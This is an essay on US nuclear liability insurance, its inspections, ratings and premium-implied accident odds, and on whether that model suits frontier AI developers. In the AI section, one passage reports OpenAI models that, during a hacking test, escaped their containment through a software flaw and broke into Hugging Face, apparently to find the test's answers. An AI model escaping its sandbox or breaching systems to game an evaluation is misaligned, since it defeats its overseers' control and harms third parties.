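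According to the TVA Office of the Inspector General, ANI recalculates the factor every year from the latest three years of data, and rated recommendations are one of several components that affect it by different amounts. Breitmaier said that a site's failure to deal with natural hazards, such as floods, could also affect its factor.

The factor redistributes premium among the sites. Suppose three sites would each pay $1.5 million before the factor is applied, and ANI gives them factors of 0.95, 1 and 1.05 (invented figures). They then pay $1.425 million, $1.5 million and $1.575 million, so ANI still collects $4.5 million. Since ANI measures performance against the rest of the fleet, a site can improve and still pay more if the others improve faster. If every site improves equally, no site's premium falls, although all may get larger refunds later.

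TVA's figure of $40,000 to $90,000 is about 3 to 6 per cent of the average premium for a two-reactor site in 2019. Assuming refunds at the 2018 rate and 3 per cent interest, a surcharge of that size costs about $19,000 to $44,000 after refunds. A 1,000-megawatt reactor at full power earns about $40,000 an hour if its electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, so the saving on insurance will hardly affect a manager's decision whether to drain and inspect a large tank. The recommendation may still influence the manager as an expert opinion, or because a future claimant's lawyer could ask why the plant ignored it.

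### Reviewing a reactor that nobody has built yet

ANI has more influence over new designs because it can refuse to issue a policy. About three years before the March 2026 interview, it formed a working group of underwriters, engineers, lawyers and claims staff to review new reactor technologies. Breitmaier said that ANI "does not rubber-stamp new policies". A review can be slow because ANI has a small staff, or because the technology is unfamiliar or the site has an industrial past.

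ANI looks closely at contamination already in the ground because its policy does not cover contamination from before the policy began. It needs enough data to tell old contamination from anything the new reactor might add. Collecting that data can take months at a former industrial or nuclear site, but goes much faster at an undeveloped site or an existing plant that ANI already knows. At an old coal plant, ANI wants to know how the previous owner shut it down and whether anyone cleaned up the hazards.

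Breitmaier said that a data centre beside a reactor could raise the premium, because an accident could contaminate a very valuable building. The data centre usually does not affect the technical review.

ANI also tracks new fuels, coolants and ways of controlling the nuclear reaction. In Breitmaier's view, new technology creates new liability exposures but not necessarily more risk. ANI insured early versions of some of these designs in the 1950s and 1960s, which gave it useful experience, but only from a small number of plants. Breitmaier acknowledged that even the recycled designs have changed significantly.

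Under the older licensing route, ANI typically provides a $1 million standby policy during construction, often before the plant has finished setting up its safety programmes. Its engineers then keep reviewing the project for years. To judge whether a new operator is ready, they rely partly on other organisations' inspections, looking first at the NRC's evaluation and then, if available, at the work of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own evaluator.

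### Four sets of inspectors

An American reactor operator answers to four bodies that inspect its plant.

| | ANI | NRC | INPO | NEIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its power | Insurance contract | Federal law and the operating licence | Membership and pressure from other owners | Membership and insurance contract |
| Who pays for it | Policyholders, through premiums | Mostly licence holders, through fees | Member companies, through dues | Member companies, through premiums |
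| Focus | Claims by the public and contract workers | Public safety, including severe accidents | Quality of operation and management | Damage to the plant and long outages |
| Frequency | Periodic visits | Resident inspectors all year, plus visiting teams | About every two years | Periodic visits |
| Who learns the findings | The operator and ANI | The public, except on security | The plant's owner; other chief executives hear the grade | The operator and NEIL |
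| Main sanctions | Surcharge; suspension of cover | Fines, orders and closure | Poor grades and pressure on executives | Higher premiums; loss of cover |

The NRC is the only one of the four with the legal power to close a plant. It keeps inspectors at every operating plant and sends specialists to examine particular subjects. It grades findings by colour, from green for very low safety significance to red for high, and it inspects a plant more heavily as its record worsens. Residents, journalists and competitors can read most of the reports.

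INPO has no power to close a plant, and it works largely in private. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) credits it with a major part in the industry's improvement after Three Mile Island. INPO's teams examine staff knowledge, the condition of equipment, the quality of procedures and the effectiveness of management. By 2010 they had carried out more than 1,200 evaluations, about 16 per plant over 30 years.

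At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives of all the power companies how each company had scored, on a scale from one (best) to five (worst). One executive called it "management by embarrassment". INPO at first circulated its full reports throughout the industry, but executives worried about who else might read them, and the report writers softened their criticism. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, which its chief executive, James Ellis, said made discussions more candid. This also prevents the public from checking INPO's work.

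The best-known example of INPO's influence is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the political scientist Joseph Rees described in a 1994 book. As Taylor and Wolak retell it, INPO found that the plant's managers were not enforcing standards and that head office was not supporting change, and a year later it again found serious problems. INPO's president sent a stern letter to the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner, and met the company's leaders privately, but the next evaluation was still poor. INPO then formed a panel from across the industry, which harshly criticised the senior management. The company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

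Taylor and Wolak leave out the NRC's important role. In March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The executives left the following year, while the reactors were still idle and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. INPO had identified the bad management earlier, and its panel helped persuade the board to act. But INPO's warnings alone had not been enough, and the shutdown made ignoring them much more expensive.

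NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and takes INPO's ratings into account when setting their premiums, so a low rating costs a plant's owner money. NEIL also gets detailed judgments about management from INPO that its own property inspectors might not make. A company that left INPO would put its property insurance at risk. According to NEIL (2020), NRC rules require each reactor site to carry $1.06 billion of property insurance, or as much as private sources generally offer if that is less. After an accident, the money must go first towards stabilising and decontaminating the site.

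The members own NEIL and share its losses, so a badly run plant can cost every other owner money. This gives owners a stronger reason to be strict with each other than their shared payments under the Price-Anderson Act do, since NEIL also pays for fires and breakdowns that harm nobody outside the plant. INPO has tried to encourage candour by keeping its reports private, but linking its grades to premiums gives managers a reason to hide problems from its teams.

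ANI is somewhat separate from this alliance. It says its inspections are independent and that it keeps in touch with the NRC and INPO to avoid repeating their work.

### If the NRC inspects less

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and revise its oversight of reactors to remove unnecessary burdens. He also told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, and the rule that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can. In 2026 the NRC proposed broad changes to its licensing and oversight rules to carry out the order, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

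ANI does not plan to relax its standards along with the NRC. Breitmaier said that the choice between the two established licensing routes does not change ANI's view of a reactor's risk, and that its approach to preventing losses will stay the same for new technologies and new kinds of owner. If the NRC does less in radiation protection, ANI's requirements could become stricter than the NRC's at some plants.

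But ANI could not replace the NRC. Taylor and Wolak put the NRC's staff at about 4,000 in 2012, while Breitmaier repeatedly warned developers that ANI's small team could delay their projects. ANI also uses each plant's regulatory record in the Engineering Rating Factor and follows the NRC's evaluations of new operators, so it would know less if the NRC inspected less. A clean record would then be weaker evidence that a plant is well run.

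Higher federal dose limits would help ANI win lawsuits, because most federal courts require people who sue over radiation to show that the plant exceeded those limits. But workers and neighbours might then receive larger doses and more of them might sue, and ANI has to pay for the defence even when it wins.

Some new reactors will start outside this system. As of March 2026, the Department of Energy planned to authorise 11 pilot projects itself, without an NRC licence. The government already indemnifies reactors that run under the department's authority, so ANI does not insure them and has no contract that would let it inspect them. Breitmaier said ANI was watching how these projects might later move to commercial operation under the NRC. If they did, ANI would have to assess reactors that had already run, and perhaps contaminated their sites, without any of the usual years of review.

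### Who pays the inspector

ANI earns its income from the companies it inspects, which is a familiar problem in other industries. A credit rating agency paid by the company selling a bond may hesitate to give the bond a poor grade, because the company can go to another agency. The agency keeps its fee even if the bond later fails and investors lose their money.

ANI is in a stronger position on both counts. Cover is compulsory and ANI is the only seller, so an operator that dislikes a recommendation cannot switch to a more lenient insurer. The Act allows other proof of financial protection, including self-insurance, but an owner would have to show that it could provide $500 million.

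ANI's members also lose money when a plant fails, and those that reinsure NEIL's property cover could pay twice. Rating agencies rarely have such a direct reason to judge accurately.

The members' stake is smaller than it looks, though, because the refund reserve and NEIL's share of the liability risk would pass much of a first large loss to the power companies. Once an accident has used up the $500 million, further damage does not increase ANI's liability under the policy, so ANI has little financial reason to care whether the accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

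Having no competitors can also make an inspector lazy. ANI pays its engineers from the quarter of the premium that also covers its members' profit, so every extra inspection leaves less for the members. If ANI had a rival, that rival might win customers by hiring better engineers and preventing more claims. ANI probably keeps inspecting because lawsuits steadily cost it money, which would explain why it inspects most where lawsuits start.

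ANI also depends on the survival of the industry it inspects. In his 2002 testimony, Quattrocchi told senators that ANI's representatives were "not advocates for any particular energy source", and in the next sentence called nuclear power safe, reliable and environmentally friendly. This does not show that ANI's engineers are lenient. However, like INPO and NEIL, ANI has good reason to keep a plant's problems out of the news, because publicity can bring lawsuits and political trouble.

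The NRC is also funded largely by fees from the plants, but Congress sets its budget and outsiders can read its findings. If ANI's inspectors overlooked a serious problem, or dropped a recommendation too easily, the public would normally have no way to find out. The Sequoyah and Watts Bar recommendations became public only because the plants' owner is a federal corporation with an inspector general.

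## Whether the insurer's pricing and inspections made plants safer

People who call nuclear insurance a success may mean that the insurers estimated the odds of an accident well, that their ratings identified the safer plants, or that their prices and inspections prevented accidents. Only the third would make the insurer a kind of regulator, because an insurer can estimate risk accurately without reducing it.

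### The odds implied by the premiums

The usual evidence that insurers judged the risk well compares the accident rate implied by their premiums with a government estimate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums a rate of about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (the Rasmussen report) had estimated one core melt every 20,000 reactor-years. The Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500 reactor-years. Trout calls the gap between the two estimates "two orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100), but it is a factor of 50.

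The 1981 study was meant to price a new insurance pool that would pay for dismantling wrecked reactors. It used this formula:

P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)

The study estimated the yearly chance of a large accident from the insurers' premiums. The premium for liability cover averaged $380,000 in 1981. The study subtracted the 30 per cent that went on expenses and took 99 per cent of the remainder, because large accidents accounted for that share of losses. It then divided the result by the average cost of a large accident to the insurers, assumed to be between $73 million and $93 million, which gives a chance of between 1 in 277 and 1 in 353. After adjusting for interest and refunds, and doing a similar exercise with property premiums, the study settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

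Trout treats this as evidence that the insurers were accurate in advance. But the insurers set the 1981 premiums after Three Mile Island, and the study also used that accident to define a large loss. The two estimates also describe different events. The insurers had to pay for evacuations and lawsuits, while the Rasmussen report counted core melts and predicted that most would cause less than $1 million of damage to other people's property.

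A fairer test uses premiums from before the accident. Herbert Denenberg, who served as Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, used premiums to estimate the chance of a costly accident at a 1973 licensing hearing for Three Mile Island. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood 1981) describes his calculation. Insurers charged $1,000 a year for each million dollars of cover between $40 million and $95 million. About $580 of that was available for losses, which implies a 1 in 1,700 chance each year that an accident would cost that much.

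Wood then applied the same price list to a loss of $25 million, the size of the Three Mile Island settlement, and got a chance of 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year. The Rasmussen report implied 1 in 33,000 for an accident that costly. One such accident had occurred in 500 reactor-years, so the insurers had underestimated the risk by a factor of two and the government by a factor of 66. Wood pointed out that Congress had passed the Price-Anderson Act on the opposite assumption, that the insurers were too cautious.

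This is the best evidence that the insurers judged the risk well, but the same price list was much less accurate for small accidents. It implied a 1 in 53 chance per reactor-year of an accident costing $1 million, or about nine in 500 reactor-years. Only one occurred, at Three Mile Island, and by 1981 all other reactor claims had cost the pools less than $350,000 in total.

The $1,000 rate may have been a minimum charge rather than an estimate of the odds. Wood reports that the pools' general manager said no company would tie up its money for less. Every operator also had to buy the full amount of cover, so the insurers had little reason to care how they divided the price between the first million dollars of cover and the last.

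In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) used the premium to make another estimate of the risk of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. They assumed that 60 per cent of an $800,000 premium went on administration and that such an event would cost the insurers $35 million on average. This implies an annual chance of about 1 in 110 per reactor, or nearly one event a year across 100 reactors, yet the NRC has never declared one. Dubin and Rothwell acknowledged that the premium might instead reflect very high administrative costs.

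| Estimate | Premiums from | Event | Implied chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denenberg | 1973 | Loss of $40 million to $95 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| Wood, same price list | 1973 | Loss of $25 million | 1 in 1,060 |
| The 1981 study | 1981 | Loss of $25 million or more | about 1 in 400 |
| Dubin and Rothwell | about 1987 | Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | about 1 in 110 |

### Checking the odds against real events

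Trout also cites the NRC's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992), which he reads as supporting the insurers' figure. The review drew on near-accidents as well as accidents. If a pump fails, for example, and analysts think there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the remaining safeguards would fail too, the event counts as a thousandth of an accident. Adding up these fractions for each year shows how the danger has changed, even when no core melts.

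In August 1982 the NRC told its licensing boards about an earlier study of this kind, which estimated the rate of severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or roughly 1 in 590 to 1 in 220. That range includes the 1981 study's 1 in 400, but the two estimates are not independent. Three Mile Island was one of three events that contributed heavily to the range, and one accident in 500 reactor-years by itself gives a rate of 2 per 1,000.

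The industry disputed the result. According to a letter in the files of the NRC (1983), INPO concluded that the study had overstated the danger by a factor of thirty, which would make the chance between 1 in 6,700 and 1 in 18,000. INPO lowered its estimate to account for the expected effect of repairs made since the accidents. It also counted the reactor-years from 1979 to 1982 but left out that period's near-accidents, which was bound to lower the rate. By 1985 the NRC's estimate was about 1 in 3,300, between the insurers' figure and the Rasmussen report's.

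American plants have run for roughly 4,700 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another accident on that scale. At the insurers' figure of one in 400 reactor-years, they would have had about 12. Counting Three Mile Island and the years before it, the record is one accident in about 5,200 reactor-years, which is closer to the Rasmussen figure than to the insurers'.

The plants may have become much safer after 1979, or the premiums may always have been too high for the risk. Even if the risk never changed, the only accident had about a one in ten chance of coming in the first 500 reactor-years. The insurers were right to distrust the certainty claimed in the Rasmussen report, but a single accident can't confirm a risk of 1 in 400.

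### Why a premium is a poor guide to the odds

In 2019 a site with one reactor paid an average of $987,000 for $450 million of cover. ANI keeps about a quarter of the premium for expenses and profit and later refunds most of the rest, so dividing the cover by the premium doesn't show how often the insurers expected a full loss. The result, once in 456 years, assumes that the whole premium pays for full losses.

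| Assumption | Implied chance of a large loss per year |
|---|---|
| The whole premium pays for full losses | 1 in 456 |
| ANI refunds 70 per cent of the premium | 1 in 1,520 |
| Only the unrefunded part of the reserve, about $59,000, pays for losses | 1 in 7,600 |
| The same, but an average large loss is $150 million | 1 in 2,500 |

The third line assumes that ANI refunds 92 per cent of the reserve, as it did in 2018. If the insurers also counted on the interest the reserve earns over ten years, about $255,000 at 3 per cent, the result would return to about 1 in 1,400. Including the cost of routine lawsuits would have the opposite effect. The pools have spent about $7 million a year on average on claims unrelated to Three Mile Island. That would be about $120,000 for each of the 58 sites with operating reactors, twice the $59,000, though some of those claims fell under other policies.

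Refunds also depend on the losses that occur. An insurer that truly expected a full loss at each reactor every 456 years would expect one across the fleet about every five years, and so would not plan on large refunds. The 1981 study assumed that refunds would be small, partly on the grounds that another major accident was very likely within ten years. This was circular, because the study assumed a high accident rate while trying to infer one. A better reason was that, at 1980 interest rates, a dollar returned after ten years was worth only 34 cents.

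Trout finds further signs of sound pricing in the pool's profits and in its members' willingness to keep more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. Neither is strong evidence, because we would expect profits in a business that has never had a full loss, and keeping more risk has become easier now that the reserve for refunds is larger than the limit on any one site.

The refund figures imply that policyholders paid about $1.7 billion in premiums from 1957 to 2008, and claims and legal expenses to 2018 came to $522 million. That gives a rough loss ratio (the share of premiums spent on claims) of 31 per cent before refunds and about 58 per cent after them. Trout considers a ratio below 40 per cent a sign of overpricing, but the ratio after refunds is within the normal range. ANI's prices therefore look reasonable for the ordinary claims it has faced, though the ratio is little help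 in judging whether they are right for a catastrophe.

### Whether the ratings follow each plant's safety

An insurer could misjudge the average risk and still know which plants were riskier than others. ANI compares plants through its Engineering Rating Factor. According to Dubin and Rothwell, in 1987 the factor took account of radiation exposure, regulatory performance, significant events and containment integrity. Once a reactor had run for two years, the factor could cut its premium by up to 20 per cent or raise it by up to 30 per cent.

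The main research on this question is John Gudgel's 2022 dissertation and his 2023 article, *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*. The article compares liability and property premiums with key measures of nuclear safety and reports a relationship between them. Trout, citing the dissertation, reports that the Engineering Rating Factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with INPO's safety index. Trout does not give the correlation's sample, period or strength, which are needed to judge how much it shows.

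Some correlation with the NRC's findings is inevitable, because the factor includes the plant's regulatory record. If ANI gave equal weight to four uncorrelated measures, one of them the NRC record, the factor's correlation with that record would be 1/√4, or 0.5, even if the other three measures were useless. The real weights are unequal, so the true correlation could be higher or lower.

The link with INPO is more interesting because INPO keeps its evaluations largely private. But INPO's index includes automatic shutdowns and unplanned losses of output, and ANI also looks at abnormal events, so a plant that had many such events in a year would probably score poorly with both, even if ANI's engineers had noticed nothing themselves.

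Property premiums raise the same difficulty more directly. NEIL uses INPO's ratings when setting them, so they should follow INPO's view of a plant. Liability premiums depend heavily on a reactor's size and location, which is another complication.

The evidence suggests that ANI's ratings are at least not arbitrary. An insurer can price well by using the NRC's work, and doing so is cheaper than repeating it. But to show that ANI's engineers add something, a study would have to find that the rating factor predicts a plant's later problems better than the NRC's published findings do alone.

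### What else changed after 1979

American plants have run much better since Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak report that the fleet produced less than 50 per cent of its possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns were already becoming rarer before the accident and declined faster afterwards. They fell most at the plants that had been most prone to them. INPO's index of safety and performance nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004.

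These are mainly measures of reliability. A plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly is probably better maintained, but an owner can also avoid shutdowns by keeping a reactor running when it ought to stop. Taylor and Wolak worry about this in electricity markets where the price can briefly reach $3,000 per megawatt-hour.

They offer several explanations for the improvement, and insurance is not among them. INPO and the NRC pushed plants towards standard operating procedures. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' joint research body, developed safety guidelines and ways of detecting worn parts. Ownership also became more concentrated, and the number of companies operating plants fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25 by 2012. Operators with several reactors could apply what they learned at one to the others.

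Owners also had a financial reason to improve. In 1988, for example, California began paying the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed price for its electricity, well above its running costs, so every extra hour of operation was profitable. Other states adopted similar schemes, and wholesale markets later had much the same effect.

Some of the NRC's new requirements addressed what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island, where operators misunderstood the state of the reactor. Plants had to install computer displays of the most important safety readings, set up emergency centres, and rewrite their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to a dangerous condition without first working out its cause. Dubin and Rothwell count more than 700 forced shutdowns caused by operator error since the mid-1970s, so there was plenty of room to reduce such errors.

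After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, bore losses that its liability insurance did not cover, which was a warning to every other owner. In June 1979 the company arranged $412 million of credit to pay for replacement electricity. State regulators also stopped it from earning a return on either reactor, including the undamaged one, which did not restart until October 1985.

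ANI may have contributed to the improvement, particularly in radiation protection, where its inspectors concentrated. But they were already visiting plants before 1979, so the visits alone can't explain why plants improved faster afterwards. Taylor and Wolak's list leaves out insurers, but that is only weak evidence that they didn't contribute, since the paper was mainly about what banks could learn from INPO.

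### How much money the rating puts at stake

The average premium for a one-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, or about 0.35 per cent of the roughly $315 million that a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in a year. If the range of premiums that Dubin and Rothwell describe still applies, the best-rated plant would pay $220,000 less than the average and the worst-rated $330,000 more. The reactor earns the $550,000 difference in about 14 hours at full power.

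A plant's rating is a tiny financial incentive compared with what its owner could lose from an accident or a long shutdown. At the prices Dubin and Rothwell used, replacing the output of an 850-megawatt reactor cost about $1 million a day. (They give a yearly total of $510 million, but their inputs produce about $365 million.) The rating can still matter to a manager who dislikes explaining a poor score to the board.

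Larger charges tied to safety might work better. Dubin and Rothwell modelled when a utility would install a $17 million safety system that would cut its chance of an accident by a tenth. Part of the cost would fall each year as other companies gained experience, so the utility had a reason to wait. Dubin and Rothwell then varied the maximum retrospective premium.

| Maximum payment after an accident | Discount for installing the system | Years until the average plant installs it |
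|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | 3.81 |
| $65 million | None | 3.58 |
| $65 million | 30 per cent | 1.65 |

In a model where owners calculate carefully and cannot pass the payments on to customers, raising everyone's payment thirteenfold brought installation forward by less than three months. Adding the discount brought it forward by almost two more years. With a maximum payment of only $5 million, the same discount made a difference of about two months. These results show what such charges might do, not how plants have behaved.

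A Senate bill in the 1985–86 session would have let the NRC charge some reactors less according to their size, location and other hazards. The bill did not pass, and every large reactor still owes the same amount.

### The wider dispute over regulation by insurance

Legal scholars have debated the same question in many other industries, and Trout cites work on it going back to 2004. In 2012 Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers often act as regulators, because they have to estimate harm, decide which precautions are worthwhile and check that customers take them. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, paid for research, audited customers or lobbied for stricter rules, which supports this view. Car insurers, for instance, pressed the government to require airbags.

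Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz gave a much less favorable account in 2022. Competing insurers may charge too little to win customers, and an insurer that pays for safety research cannot stop its rivals from using the results. Some insurers encourage customers to tick boxes or hide information, which can reduce legal liability without preventing harm. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes makes an industry safer, but they disagree about how often and by how much.

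Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, tries to settle the matter by asking when insurance should make a company safer. Insurance gives a company less reason to take care, which is called moral hazard, but the insurer's safety work may make the company more careful. Trout calls the difference a net regulatory effect when the second effect is larger. The baseline is the care the company would have taken without insurance, not perfect safety.

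An insurer's pricing and inspections can make a company safer only if the company would otherwise take too little care. It may do so because it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, expects a government rescue, underestimates rare disasters, or is racing a competitor. Trout thinks insurers can improve safety most where an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people who aren't the company's customers, since they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

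Whether an insurer improves safety depends on the kind of risk and customer, the kind of insurer, and the structure of the market. Trout favours a specialised insurer without competitors, ideally a mutual, and rules that direct liability to one party and do not require victims to prove fault. An insurer without competitors can spend money on safety without rivals copying its work, and its customers cannot leave for a laxer insurer.

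ANI fits this description fairly well, although it is not a mutual. It is a specialist with no American competitor, and most liability for a plant falls under a single policy. It can inspect plants, adjust premiums and suspend cover. Moral hazard is probably also small, because the policy does not cover damage to the owner's reactor.

Even under good conditions, the insurers may still have had only a small effect on safety. They have little reason to prevent an accident from growing beyond their $500 million limit. The 1981 study reported that their liability policy had no deductible, although deductibles are a standard way to keep customers careful. The Tennessee Valley Authority left two of ANI's recommendations open for seven years. A modest effect on routine radiation hazards seems plausible, but nobody has demonstrated an effect on severe accidents.

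### The records that could settle it

Severe accidents are too rare to show directly whether the insurer's pricing and inspections made plants safer. If the true rate is 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, the present fleet would have one about every 53 years, and halving the rate would lengthen the interval to about 106 years. No researcher could detect that change in a working lifetime. There are also no uninsured American power reactors to compare with the insured ones.

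Researchers could look instead at more common problems, such as leaks into groundwater, workers' radiation doses, and the near-accidents that the NRC already tracks. For that, ANI would have to release each site's Engineering Rating Factor by year, its inspection dates, and every recommendation with its surcharge and the date the plant complied. Arceneaux and colleagues published the pool's total premiums, refunds and claims, but totals cannot show whether a plant improved after ANI put pressure on it.

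With those records, a researcher could compare plants that ANI inspected early in a given year with similar plants it inspected later. If leaks fell first at the plants inspected first, the inspections probably helped. This comparison works only if the timing of inspections was unrelated to the plants' problems. If ANI went to its worst plants first, its inspections would seem to cause problems that already existed.

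Surcharges allow a similar test. ANI sometimes makes a recommendation and only later counts it in the premium. If plants comply no faster once the surcharge begins, the advice matters more than the surcharge. The researcher would also need the dates of NRC and INPO visits, because if ANI, the NRC and INPO had all complained about a drain before the plant repaired it, the repair alone wouldn't show whose complaint led to it.

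## How far the nuclear case applies to AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The largest liability cover reported for any of them is OpenAI's. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the company had arranged up to $300 million for new AI risks. After inflation, that is less than the $60 million the nuclear pools offered in 1957, which was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars.

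### What developers can buy

The fullest account of the market is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. One of its recommendations is licensed private auditors for AI, which its sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, promotes. Brokers describe the same shortage of insurance as the paper. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that supply the models.

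AI developers pay large claims mostly with their own money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not fully cover the settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic has reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can bring tax advantages and access to reinsurers, but its owner still bears any loss that the captive does not pass on to them.

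In a prospectus filed in October 2026, before its planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list even unlikely dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a measured estimate, but it is consistent with what insurers are offering.

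Ordinary business policies are also changing. Trout found in late 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those caused by a chatbot's false statements. In January 2026, standard wording for excluding AI claims became available to American insurers, and more than 60 insurance groups have since filed to use AI exclusions. State regulators had approved over 80 per cent of the requests by April, according to The Information. The insurer W.R. Berkley's exclusion removes cover for any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover for a claim because of a plaintiff's accusation alone. Insurers that receive approval don't have to use the wording, and AIG says it has no current plans to.

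These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A few specialists sell those businesses separate cover, with limits of $25 million to $50 million. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insurability are exaggerated, because existing policies are already paying some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop. They may well be right about everyday errors, but Trout points out that catastrophes are different because existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim.

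Insurers have introduced exclusions for AI risks without offering comparable replacement cover. Nuclear insurers also excluded serious nuclear hazards from their ordinary policies in 1958, but by then their pools were already selling $60 million of cover for those hazards.

### The argument for copying the nuclear system

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is among those who want governments to make developers buy liability insurance on the nuclear model. The argument needs five premises:

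1. The worst losses would exceed a developer's assets, so liability alone deters too little.
2. Insurers can define the event they cover and trace it to one firm.
3. Insurers can model the risk without a record of losses.
4. A few firms, all required to buy cover, would support a specialist insurer.
5. One accident does not strike every policyholder at once.

Reactors did not fully satisfy all of these either, so the fair test is whether AI developers fall much further short.

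### Whether developers could pay for the harm

A small utility in the 1950s could easily have caused more damage than it could pay for, but the largest AI developers are far richer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion.

Trout used company finances from mid-2025 to assess which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Trout thought a liability of that size would probably bankrupt the start-ups, except possibly Anthropic if its investors stayed calm, but Anthropic now has enough money to pay six times that amount.

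This weakens the usual case for compulsory insurance. A company with $131 billion would itself pay for any accident costing less than that, so it already has a reason to prevent one. A $20 billion policy would reduce its financial stake in preventing those accidents, and would add little if losses exceeded $131 billion and the company's money ran out.

One reply is that the money may be gone by the time victims sue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, and many smaller developers have far less cash. Trout mainly replies that even rich developers may take too little care, because they are racing for market share, their safety research also helps rivals that did not pay for it, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. An accident like Three Mile Island would also hurt the whole industry's reputation, so the developer that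 caused it would bear only part of the damage. These are good reasons for someone to check developers' work but weaker reasons for insurance, because the nuclear record contains little evidence that premiums change how a rich company behaves.

Insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, warns that insurance will probably not make companies bear the costs of their activities unless courts can hold them liable. A developer that expects to win its lawsuits has little liability to insure. The Price-Anderson Act makes reactor operators give up most of their defences after the worst releases, but American law has no similar rule for AI. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report risks and safeguards, but *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety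 Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that it does not focus on liability for harm.

### Whether insurers can define the event and find the firm

A reactor stands in a fixed location, and instruments can detect radioactive material that escapes from it. American courts have still disagreed about what counts as a nuclear incident, so a definition of an AI accident could be useful without being perfect.

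Some AI accidents would have one source and an outside victim, like a release from a reactor, but the victim may not be able to identify the source. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face could not tell who the intruder was when it disclosed the break-in. The public found out five days later because OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

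Responsibility is harder to assign when harm passes through a developer's customer. If a clinic's software gives a patient dangerous advice, the cause could be the model, the way a software company adapted it, or a doctor who ignored a warning. CSIS notes that models now run inside millions of business processes, while the nuclear system covers about a hundred reactors at known sites.

Contracts shift much of this risk from developers to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Under that clause, a clinic that had paid $20,000 could recover no more than that amount, even if it owed an injured patient $5 million. Because the patient never signed the contract, they could still sue OpenAI, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was at fault.

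Channelling could help, since a law could make the developer's insurance pay for the harm no matter who was at fault. Someone would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the law would have to define the covered event in advance. For example, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack. They settled in January 2024.

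The nuclear approach fits accidents inside a developer's own systems reasonably well, but it is much less suited to harm caused through customers, who account for most of a developer's business.

### Whether insurers can price the risk without past losses

Nuclear insurers never worked out the true odds of a catastrophe. They ranked plants against one another, set cautious premiums, limited how much they could lose and later refunded most of what they had charged. AI insurers could do all of this without knowing the true odds either.

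AI insurers would start with even less information than nuclear insurers did. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability. Two of the failures concerned the size of the largest possible loss and how little insurers know about their customers' use of AI. Known losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

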